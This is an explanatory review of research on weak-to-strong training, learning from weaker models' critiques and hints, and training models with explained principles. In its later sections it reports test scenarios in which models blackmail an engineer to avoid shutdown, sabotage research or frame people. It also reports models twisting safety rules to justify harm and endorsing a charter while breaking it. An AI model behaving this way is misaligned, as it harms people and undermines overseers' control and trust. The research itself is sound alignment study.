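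Yuan and colleagues report a recovery score that hides this harm. It resembles the performance gap recovered, but the ceiling is the student's score after reinforcement learning:

recovery = (trained student − teacher) / (student after reinforcement learning − teacher)

For the unfiltered traces from the 0.5B teacher, this gives (52.0 − 32.2) / (80.2 − 32.2) = 19.8 / 48.0 = 0.41. Training lowered the student's score by 8.2 points, from 60.2 to 52.0, but recovery is still positive because the formula starts from the teacher's score of 32.2, which the student had far exceeded before training. The untrained student would have a recovery of (60.2 − 32.2) / 48.0 = 0.58, so with this teacher, any recovery below 0.58 means that training lowered the student's score.

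Starting from the student's own score gives (52.0 − 60.2) / (80.2 − 60.2) = −8.2 / 20.0 = −0.41, the same number with the opposite sign. For the filtered traces from the 1.5B teacher, recovery is 0.94 either way, because teacher and student started with almost the same score. "Performance gap recovered", the measure Burns and colleagues use, has the same weakness, since it also starts from the supervisor's score. A reader needs the strong model's score before training to tell whether a positive number means improvement.

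### How weak were the teachers?

The small teacher models in these experiments had already gone through reinforcement learning on maths problems, with rewards for correct answers. Ground truth therefore influenced even their unfiltered traces.

This earlier training seems to have mattered more than the teacher's size. When the 7B student learned from a 32B teacher that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, it scored 67.2 per cent, four points lower than when it learned from all of the 1.5B teacher's traces. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to write out its reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy.

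In some of the other experiments, the teacher was "weak" only in being smaller than its student. A 14B student scored 62.2 per cent on MATH before training, and its 7B teacher scored 77.8. A 32B student scored 60.4, and its 14B teacher scored 80.6. Learning from a teacher that is better at the task is closer to ordinary distillation than to weak-to-strong training.

The 0.5B teacher was the only one far behind its student on MATH, and its unfiltered traces harmed the student. Results on AMC, a test of 40 competition problems, are more encouraging. The 1.5B teacher solved 11 problems and the 7B student solved 16. The student solved 21 after training on all of the teacher's traces and 25 after training on the filtered ones. With reinforcement learning, it solved 23. The differences are uncertain with so few problems, but here a clearly weaker teacher did help without a filter.

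### What the student took from the traces

One problem that Yuan and colleagues print in full suggests what the student learned. The task is to find the last digit of a very large count of nested sets. Before training, the student made a mistaken assumption, wrote a short computer program and gave the wrong answer. The teacher correctly reduced the problem to adding the tenth powers of the numbers from 2 to 11, but then wrote that 5 to the tenth power ends in 0 instead of 5, so its answer was wrong too. After training, the student set out its reasoning as the teacher had, avoided the arithmetic mistake and got the right answer.

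The student's response was also about three times as long as before. The student may have learned from the teacher to work through a problem in steps, and then relied on its own better arithmetic. This would explain why traces with wrong answers worked nearly as well as the unfiltered mixture. If so, the traces mostly drew out abilities the student already had, though they may also have taught it something new.

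In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give another reason to think so. They used reinforcement learning to train models on as few as eight maths problems. A Qwen model that had already been trained on an extra trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of mathematical text gained 29.7 points on MATH before its progress on the training problems levelled off. A larger model from the Llama family gained 10.8 points. Yuan and colleagues' 7B student was one of these mathematical Qwen models, so it may have needed very little prompting. Yuan and colleagues tested no students from other families.

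They also didn't train a student on the teacher's final answers alone, so we can't tell how much the reasoning added. Rahman and colleagues made a similar comparison by fine-tuning a small Llama model on either full reasoning traces or final solutions to the same problems. They then gave it reinforcement learning with a weak signal, such as very few problems or many wrong labels. Only the models trained on traces then improved on new problems. This is good evidence that training on reasoning traces can prepare a model to learn from weak supervision. But the weak signal came after the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that a weak model's traces would be good enough.

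Extra text can also help for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7B model to rate conversations for qualities such as how natural they sounded. Some versions learned only from ratings, and others from ratings with explanations. Across six datasets and three qualities, the versions with explanations predicted the ratings better in all 18 comparisons.

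The researchers then replaced the explanations with random sequences of words. Some of these also improved the model, provided they shared much of the real explanations' vocabulary. Shah and colleagues think the extra text makes it harder for the model to memorise its training examples. The versions trained only on ratings often began to do worse on new conversations after one pass through the data, while the others stayed stable. These teachers weren't weaker than the student, but the result shows why a comparison with training on labels alone isn't enough. To show that a weak model's reasoning is useful, researchers would also have to train the strong model on text of the same length that contained no reasoning.

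### A weak model comments on a strong model's answer

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* first tests a weak model's critiques without any training. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, answers a question. A 3.8-billion-parameter model from the same family critiques the answer, and Phi-4 revises its answer in response.

The researchers used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a required length. They also tested how much the quality of a critique mattered. For each question, they looked for a "best" critique that had led Phi-4 from a wrong answer to a right one, and a "worst" critique that had done the opposite. They then gave Phi-4 the chosen critique on every attempt at that question.

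| | GPQA, one attempt | GPQA, any of 16 right | IFEval, one attempt | IFEval, any of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 50.5% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 77.8% |
| A new critique for each answer | 52.0% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| "Best" critique, reused | 51.5% | 92.4% | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| Random critique, reused | 52.0% | 87.4% | 71.3% | 88.5% |
| "Worst" critique, reused | 51.5% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |

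The ten-point gain on IFEval with one attempt is the most promising result, because nobody used the right answers to choose the critiques. But even the worst critiques led to a score of 68.3 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent without a critique. Some of the gain may therefore come from the revision itself. A model that missed an instruction the first time could follow it when revising, whatever the critic wrote.

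With a single attempt, there was only one critique to choose from, so the "best" and "worst" critiques should have been the same, and the gap between 73.8 and 68.3 may be mostly chance. The scores for 16 attempts are more reliable and lead to the same conclusion. The score with the worst critiques was 88.0 per cent, ten points higher than with no critique and only three points lower than with the best ones.

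The experiment didn't include the obvious control, which is to ask Phi-4 to revise its answer without a critique. Only the models that received critiques got a second try.

On GPQA, the worst critiques removed the whole benefit over 16 attempts, which suggests that the critiques' content mattered more there. However, this score counts a question as solved if any of the 16 answers is right, so varied answers can raise it. With four options, 16 random guesses would include the right one 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75^16). A stream of different critiques could raise the score simply by making Phi-4 change its answer more often. Reusing one critique would make its revisions more alike, which might be why random critiques did worse when reused. With one attempt, critiques raised the GPQA score by only 1.5 points.

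A third test used stronger models that reason at length before answering. The larger model solved 43 of 60 hard competition problems alone and 45 after a critique from a much smaller model, which had solved 24. The gain was small, but the critic was clearly weaker than the model it helped.

### Training on critiques that worked

If critiques help, a developer would want the strong model to keep the benefit when the critic isn't there. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* proposes a training loop for this:

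1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model comments on every answer.
3. The strong model revises each answer after reading the comment.
4. A filter keeps the comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful as guidance.
5. The strong model trains to respond without the comment as it would have responded with it.

In the last step, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy is given the comment and, at each point in the original answer, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student copy does the same without the comment, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. The loop then starts again with new answers, so that the critic can comment on the mistakes the strong model makes now.

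The method is meant for tasks that a weak supervisor can't judge, but the filter in its fourth step needs ground truth to check whether the revised answer is correct. The filter doesn't check whether the first answer was wrong, so a comment that looks useful can pass even if the strong model's answer was correct both before and after it.

On IFEval, training raised Phi-4's average score from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent, and the gain lasted to the end of training. The GPQA results are less convincing. A 4B model with a 1.7B critic improved from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent about halfway through training, then fell back to 39.3. With only 121 test questions, the peak amounts to about five more right answers, and it is the best result from ten successive versions of the model tested on those questions. By the last version, the share of questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts had risen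 from 70.3 to 76.9 per cent, but most of the gain in the average score had gone.

The study doesn't compare this training with training on the weak model's labels or on the strong model's own correct answers. The second comparison matters more because the filter already identifies correct revised answers, and a developer could train on those directly. Using the critiques is worth the trouble only if it works better than that.

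### Hints of sixteen tokens

*Woodpecker Distillation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. In it, the weak model contributes only a hint of at most 16 tokens, called a patch. The strong model starts solving a maths problem and stops partway through. The weak model reads the problem and the working so far, then suggests how to go on. The strong model then continues to an answer.

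Without any training, hints helped the strong model a little on problems it had failed. With 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 24.2 per cent by continuing without them and 26.2 per cent with them.

To train the strong model, the researchers collect 16 hints at the same point in a solution and use the known answer to sort them into those that led to a right answer and those that didn't. They then compare how the two groups change the strong model's predictions for the next tokens. Training raises the probability of tokens that the successful hints made more likely than the unsuccessful ones did:

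target probability ∝ original probability × (probability after successful hints / probability after unsuccessful hints)²

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model originally gives each a probability of 0.5. The first token's probability is 0.6 after successful hints and 0.4 after unsuccessful ones. Dividing each token's probability after successful hints by its probability after unsuccessful ones gives 1.5 for the first token and 0.67 for the second. Squaring these ratios and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the first token a target probability of about 0.84. The strong model learns to make this prediction without seeing any hint.

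The weak model had about as many parameters as the strong one but was much worse at mathematics. It scored 36.8 per cent on 1,763 problems, while the strong model scored 53.4 per cent. The table shows the strong model's score after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4% |
| On its own correct solutions | 53.8% |
| With hints it wrote itself | 53.4% |
| With the weaker model's hints | 54.8% |
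| With the weaker model's successful hints only | 22.1% |

The 1.4-point improvement is small, about 25 more problems solved, but a repeat run and a test with a different weak model gave nearly the same result. Ground truth was available in both comparisons with the strong model's own work, so access to the right answers can't explain the whole gain. The weaker model's hints seem to have added something the strong model's hints didn't, and Wang and colleagues suggest it was variety. A model that makes a mistake may keep suggesting the same wrong approach, while another model can suggest a new one, even if it couldn't carry it out itself.

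The drop to 22.1 per cent shows that the strong model also needed the failures. When it learned only from successful hints, it could not distinguish what made them succeed from what all hints had in common. Wang and colleagues report that imitating the hints directly also worked much less well, though they give no scores. The weak model's words helped more by changing the strong model's next steps than by giving it information.

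Writing the hints took less than 1 per cent of the time in each training step. Checking the answers they led to took 86 per cent, even though a program could do it by comparing final answers. If nobody can check the final answer, there is no way to sort the hints, and so nothing to train on.

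## Do human explanations of why train a model better than examples and rules alone?

Explaining why a model should behave a certain way can train it better than examples or rules alone, especially when developers combine explanations with examples. But the benefit is fragile. In one experiment, a few contrary examples undid it, and the model mostly stopped following principles it still endorsed.

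The supervisors here are people, and they most need to explain how a system should behave. That has no answer key, so researchers can't filter the explanations by checking a final answer, as they did with explanations from weaker models. They have to judge the explanations by how the model behaves after training. People also write very little of the training text themselves. Usually a developer writes a document of principles, and a language model turns it into millions of words of conversations, articles or stories.

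### From written comments to written principles

A rating shows which of two replies a person preferred, but not what was wrong with the other one. In 2022, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tried written comments instead. People commented on summaries by GPT-3, the model revised each summary in several ways, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions that best matched the comments. About 100 comments brought its summaries roughly to human level. That year, Anthropic also introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own replies using a short list of written principles. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model on written reasoning that applies the developer's safety rules to each request.

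Written principles leave many cases undecided. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that set one principle against another. They found thousands of cases where the developers' guidelines contradicted themselves or were ambiguous, and models from four companies resolved the conflicts differently.

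Explaining the principles is one way to deal with such gaps. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself". The document keeps some absolute prohibitions but also gives reasons for them.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company has been exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and follow the Spec's principles, and will share the results in future updates.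 OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. When OpenAI measured compliance earlier, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

### What a reason can settle

Suppose a developer gives an office assistant the rule "Ask before deleting a file" and trains it on three examples, in which the assistant asks before deleting a user's holiday photos, some old invoices and the only draft of a novel. The principle behind the rule could be to check before doing anything that can't be undone, or to check before changing anything that belongs to the user.

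| Action | If the concern is what can't be undone | If the concern is what belongs to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's holiday photos | Ask | Ask |
| Delete the user's old invoices | Ask | Ask |
| Delete the only draft of the user's novel | Ask | Ask |
| Move the user's photos to another folder | Go ahead | Ask |
| Send party invitations that the assistant wrote | Ask | Go ahead |

All three examples fit both principles, and adding more of the same kind wouldn't change that. The rule doesn't cover the last two actions. If the developer adds "because a deleted file may be gone for good", the assistant has grounds to ask before sending the invitations but not before moving the photos. An example of either action would also show which principle the developer meant, but the developer would have to think of it in advance.

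Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment like this on cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Midtraining is an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which a model trains on documents about how it should behave. Two copies of a small Llama model trained on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by valuing affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie.

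The first model preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The examples were identical for both models, so only the explanation can account for this difference. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed weaker versions of these preferences, so the examples mattered as well.

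### Good behaviour with and without the reasoning

Cheese is a toy case, and developers care more about whether reasons prevent harmful behaviour. In 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

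| Extra training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Correct actions in situations like the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Correct actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

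The small gain from correct actions alone is surprising, because every example showed the assistant resisting a temptation much like those in the tests. To get examples with reasoning, the researchers added instructions to the prompt that encouraged the assistant to reason. The resulting replies were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, while earlier ones had often just ignored the tempting option. The researchers removed the added instructions before training.

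The advice data are a better test of whether the lesson carries over to new situations, because in those conversations Claude only discusses a user's dilemma, while in the tests Claude itself has to act, using tools such as email. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the tests can hide misbehaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to use the newer methods.

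Most of the benefit of the advice data came from having Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. People supplied the standard, but Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that the researchers then trained, did the rewriting and most of the explaining. It could therefore already reason this way with the constitution in its prompt. Training got it to do so without the prompt, which looks more like eliciting an existing ability than teaching new knowledge.

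Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on two openly available models. Their documents explained, for example, how fear of being replaced can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The researchers then trained the models on simple conversations and tested them in a scenario where the model, acting as a company's email agent, discovers that it might be replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved | Qwen3-32B misbehaved |
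|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment, so its examples already contained reasoning, and adding the documents still helped. But the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples a developer needs. When Li and colleagues increased the conversations to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 learned to behave almost perfectly on the test from conversations with reasoning, without the documents. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

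### More reasons or more rules?

Li and colleagues compared two ways to expand a set of rules: explaining the reasons for them or adding more detailed rules. They wrote three sets of guidelines around the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one added many subrules. The versions with reasons and subrules were the same length, and all the models trained on the same amount of text.

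Both additions reduced misbehaviour. The reasons had a clearer advantage against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. For Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. For Qwen3, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

That makes sense if a rule is easier to twist when its purpose isn't given. An assistant told only "Ask before deleting a file" could overwrite the file and claim to have kept the rule. A subrule about overwriting would block only that move, while the reason for the rule would also count against moves the developer hadn't foreseen. But the subrules did help, so a developer who can list the important cases in advance may do almost as well with subrules as with reasons.

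### Do the reasons matter, or just the extra text?

Training on reasons works, perhaps because the reasons clarify what the examples leave ambiguous, as in the cheese experiment. Or explanatory text may just be richer training data, with more words about the right topic, more careful replies and more variety. This second explanation is a serious possibility because random words taken from real explanations sometimes helped a small model learn to rate conversations.

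Anthropic's results don't separate the effect of explaining why from the effect of better replies. When Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, both the reasoning and the general quality of the replies changed. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they compared sets of 8,000 conversations each, so the number of examples can't explain the difference, but their length or quality still could. A fairer test would compare the reasoned replies with equally long and careful ones that recommend the same actions without saying why.

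The form of the text also matters. Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents about the constitution into questions and answers with nearly the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns facts mostly from documents during pre-training, and learns how to use them mostly from conversations.

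The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a set of OpenAI experiments from March 2026. One model trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional material about AIs that behaved well, and another trained on the same amount about AIs that behaved badly. The documents also explained why the AI had not behaved the other way. Both models, and a third that had not trained on any such documents, then learned to reason about mathematics and code.

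On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the two models with documents did about equally well, and both matched or beat the one without. On tasks where the models acted on their own, all three did about equally well on average. If stories about bad AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the models are probably learning that the topic matters, and OpenAI's researchers suggest something similar.

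This is consistent with the cheese experiment. Li and colleagues followed their documents with examples of the behaviour the documents explained, while OpenAI left out safety training to see the effect of documents alone. Explanations may have little effect until the model also sees examples that they can help it interpret.

Examples can also improve behaviour substantially without any such documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, which made up a small part of its training. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than a comparison model given the same amount of reinforcement learning. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating elsewhere. The study didn't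 compare this with training on reasons, which might have added to the gain, but reasons clearly aren't the only way to get good behaviour in new situations.

### When a few examples contradict the reasons

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used a fictional shipping office to test how well such training holds up. The model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly and ignores price or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

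When the charter and profit later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheaper crew 92 per cent of the time. These results agree with the cheese experiment. But Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples (2 per cent) with ones where the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. After that change, the model trained on the charter followed it only 13 per cent of the time.

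The result is less strange than it seems, because the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives and only those 164 showed which motive to prefer. It is as if the developer of the office assistant had explained that some actions can't be undone, then added a few examples in which the assistant sends invitations without asking.

This is still a problem for human supervisors, because people who rate or write thousands of examples may well get more than 2 per cent of them wrong. If their mistakes are systematic, such as favouring replies that please the user, the model may follow the mistakes instead of the reason they gave. Weak-to-strong training has the same weakness, since strong models readily copy systematic mistakes.

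Documents were also a poor substitute for examples of each rule. The charter had seven clauses, and in another experiment the examples demonstrated only five. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent, and a smaller Gemma model's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that demonstrated these two clauses with ones that only described them. That is a problem for any plan to rely on explanations when people can't demonstrate the behaviour, as they won't be able to with a system more capable than they are.

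Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study. The charter is also mainly a procedure for choosing crews. Documents that argued for its fairness might have held up better, just as reasons held up better against policy misuse.

Differences in later training probably explain some of the disagreement between laboratories. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. In the shipping office, after reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task without written reasoning, the model trained on the charter was only slightly more likely to follow it than a model that had never seen it.

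### Stating a reason without acting on it

Students can recite a principle and still ignore it, and models can do something similar. Baines and colleagues questioned two versions of the model that had trained on the charter, one with the 164 contrary examples and one without. Both knew the clauses and endorsed the charter about equally often. Only their choices of crew showed the difference. The version with the contrary examples also broke the charter more often as following it became more expensive.

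Written reasoning didn't reliably prevent this. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a model that wrote out its thoughts used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues can't say whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or ignored them. Policy misuse is a worse version of the same problem, because the model uses the rule to argue for breaking it.

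Anthropic's experiments give some evidence on the other side. After training on documents about the constitution, the models that recalled it best also tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less. With the most successful mix of documents and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the constitution doesn't mention the test. After training on the advice data, a model in the blackmail test listed its options, refused to exploit an engineer's affair because that would be manipulative, and accepted its own replacement, so its action agreed with its stated reasons.

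The link between recall and behaviour may not be causal, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve both. The shipping experiment shows that later training can change a model's behaviour while leaving its knowledge in place. A developer therefore can't confirm that an explanation has worked by asking the model about it, and needs tests in which following the principle means giving something up.

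Even in conversation, a model may not treat the principles as its own. Kutasov and colleagues asked models the same questions in two ways, "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and got different answers. The difference remained after training on high-quality replies that followed the constitution, and was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

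## Does teaching improve the teacher when the teacher is a model or a human overseer?

A model gives better answers when researchers test each of its solutions on a second model and keep the ones that teach the second model best. Training the first model on those test results has improved it only slightly, and both gains depended on having correct answers to similar problems. The evidence about people who oversee AI is indirect. Explaining something shows people what they don't understand well, but people who let an AI do the work often learn less from the task.

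### Picking the solution that teaches best

In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a teacher model write several solutions to the same problem. For each solution, a student model read it as a worked example in its prompt, then took a short exam of similar problems. The researchers used the exam scores to choose the teacher's final answer because they assumed that clear and accurate reasoning is easier to learn from.

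One problem was Stone Game, from the programming site LeetCode. Two players take turns removing a pile of stones from either end of a row, and the program has to work out whether the first player can win. GPT-3.5 wrote eight solutions, each with an explanation and code. It also acted as the student. The exam was the other four problems in the same set, including Predict the Winner, in which players take numbers from either end of a list. The table shows what the student did on Predict the Winner after reading three different solutions.

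| Solution to Stone Game | Student's attempt at Predict the Winner |
|---|---|
| Finds the best result for short stretches of the row and builds up to the whole row | Used the same method correctly |
| Breaks the game into smaller ones, but subtracts a yes-or-no result from a number of stones | Also mixed yes-or-no results with scores, and got it wrong |
| Compares the largest pile with half of all the stones | Also used a shortcut based on the total, and got it wrong |

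An exam program passed if it gave the right output on two or three published test cases. The researchers submitted the eight solutions to LeetCode, which has many more hidden tests. The solutions passed 58 per cent of the LeetCode tests on average, and the solution with the best exam score passed them all.

But the exam added very little in this case. Solutions that passed Stone Game's published test cases averaged 99 per cent on the hidden ones, so running those few published tests would have been almost as good.

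An exam can still catch mistakes that a problem's own tests miss. The first player can always win Stone Game, so a program that always answered "yes" would pass every test without analysing the game. A student that copied it would fail on Predict the Winner, where the first player sometimes loses.

The student also needed to see the teacher's explanation. When a small Llama model read only the teacher's code, 43 per cent of its programs had the same style as the ones it wrote with no example, compared with 2 per cent when it also read the explanation. Without explanations, the exam scores no longer helped to identify the better solutions.

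### How much the exam improved maths answers

Ning and colleagues ran a larger test on 181 problems from MATH, each with three variants that used different numbers. The teacher wrote 256 solutions to each problem. After reading a solution, the student answered each variant three times, so each solution's exam score was based on nine answers.

The usual way to combine many solutions is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. Ning and colleagues instead weighted each solution's vote by its exam score. Suppose 100 solutions give the answer 12 and 60 give 15. Majority voting picks 12. But if students score 20 per cent on the exam after reading the solutions that lead to 12, and 80 per cent after reading those that lead to 15, the weighted vote is 100 × 0.2 = 20 for 12 and 60 × 0.8 = 48 for 15, so it picks 15.

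| Teacher | Student | Majority vote, 256 solutions | Exam-weighted vote, 256 solutions | Exam-weighted vote, 24 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | LLaMA3-8B | 77.9% | 83.4% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B | 81.8% | 87.9% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3-8B | 64.6% | 82.9% | 72.9% |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | 40.9% | 53.6% | 42.4% |

GPT-4o's gain of five points amounts to nine more problems solved. The last column matters because exams take a lot of compute. With 256 solutions, the student writes 2,304 exam answers for every problem, and with 24 it writes 216. With 24 solutions, the gains over majority voting were smaller, and Mistral-7B's gain of 1.6 points was no larger than the typical variation between samples.

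The comparison with majority voting also favors the new method, because majority voting uses no correct answers, while the exam requires the answers to three near-copies of each problem. The largest gain came when LLaMA3-8B taught itself, which suggests that the answer key mattered more than having a different model as the student. A fairer comparison would give the teacher the same information, such as by showing it the solved variants before it answered.

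The exam problems also had to be very similar to the original. When Ning and colleagues used the two closest problems from MATH's training set instead, only problems with a close match benefited. Exam scores on less similar problems could even make the final choice worse.

In most of these pairs, the stronger model teaches the weaker one, which is the reverse of weak supervision. GPT-4o mini's exam results serve only as a measurement, scored against an answer key, and it doesn't label or correct GPT-4o's work. Only Mistral-7B taught a clearly stronger student, and its score rose from 40.9 to 53.6 per cent. But the student could already get 64.6 per cent by majority voting on its own solutions, so it was still the better source of correct answers.

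### Does the teaching model learn anything?

Choosing among solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, so it would be just as likely to write the bad ones if given the same problem again. Ning and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a teacher on the exam results as well, using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses.

They scored each solution half on whether its answer was correct and half on the exam result. A correct solution with an exam score of 0.9 would get 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and a correct one with an exam score of 0.2 would get 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Training on correctness alone would treat the two as equal. With the exam included, their scores differ by 0.35, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.3, so the model learns to prefer the first.

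For example, two solutions both correctly divided −49 by 7. One used the fact that division reverses multiplication, and the other repeatedly subtracted 7 from 49 until nothing was left. Repeated subtraction works here but is clumsy to apply to other problems, and the shorter solution did better on the exam.

LLaMA3-8B, which was both teacher and student, scored 29.0 per cent on 500 MATH problems before this training. It scored 30.4 per cent after training on correctness alone and 32.2 per cent after training on correctness and exam results. Adding exam results led to nine more correct answers, which could be chance.

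A third method is closer to tutoring. The teacher writes a set of labelled examples, looks at which cases students get wrong after reading the examples, suggests reasons for the errors and rewrites the examples. In one round, a student misclassified an argument that aliens must have created life on Earth because nobody has proved that they didn't. The teacher suggested that the double negative was the problem and added an example containing a negative. The researchers then tested the teacher with the revised examples in its own prompt.

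After five rounds of teaching itself to spot false political statements, LLaMA3-70B reached an F1 score of 64.0 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). With three different students, including itself, it reached 67.1. Different students made different mistakes, and the teacher sometimes made the same ones. On a task about logical fallacies, however, the choice of students changed the score by less than half a point. The teacher's improvement was stored in its prompt, not in the model.

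These methods share little with the protégé effect beyond the idea of a learner. In the maths experiment, the teacher is prompted only to answer the question step by step, with no mention of a student, so it has no reason to work harder for one. It also isn't told in advance that it will teach, and being told seems to matter for people. In their slides, Ning and colleagues list a greater sense of accountability as one of the ways teaching helps people, and leave it for future research on models. Their method selects solutions by how a learner performs.

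### Training models to teach

Later research has used a learner's performance to train the teacher directly. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) rewards the teacher when its explanation makes the correct solution more probable for the student. An explanation could do this without any reasoning the student can follow, so the reward also favours steps that are probable for the student given the question and the previous steps.

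*WST* (2025) applies a similar idea to weak-to-strong teaching. The teacher writes instructions for the student, and its reward depends on how the student's average score with the instructions compares with its average over ten attempts without them. If the student scores 0.5 alone and 0.4 with the instructions, the reward is negative.

*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) trains the teacher on the student's unfinished work. The teacher has to continue from the student's reasoning, including any mistakes, instead of starting again with its own preferred method, and it gets a reward for reaching the right answer. This training might make the teacher better at recovering from mistakes in general, but the purpose is to prepare it to train the student.

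A model can become a better teacher in these ways without getting better at solving problems itself. To show that a model learns by teaching, researchers would have to test it alone before and after it teaches, and compare it with a copy given the same amount of training in solving problems.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers improved its problem solving about as much as training it to solve problems. The model also wrote shorter solutions. Practice at supervision can therefore improve a model's own ability, at least when the model judges its own work and its verdicts can be checked during training. Neither condition would hold for a weak supervisor judging work beyond its understanding.

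### Explaining a judgement and reading an explanation

According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), participants in research by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil felt that they understood everyday objects such as zips and bicycles, but lost confidence when they had to describe the mechanism in detail. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002).

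This could help someone who oversees an AI. A reviewer might be about to approve a program because it looks familiar, then try to write down why it is safe and find that they don't understand one step. They could then run another test or refuse to approve it. But trying to explain the program only corrects their confidence, and they still need a way to find out what the step does. Even tutors who notice a gap in their understanding often keep reciting the material.

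Reading an explanation can have the opposite effect. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who read explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood it, but were poor at predicting what it would decide in new cases. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews similar findings, including that people draw general conclusions about a system from an explanation of a single decision. Outside AI, *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that even a scientifically accurate video can lead viewers to overestimate how much they understood, and that giving them tasks afterwards may help.

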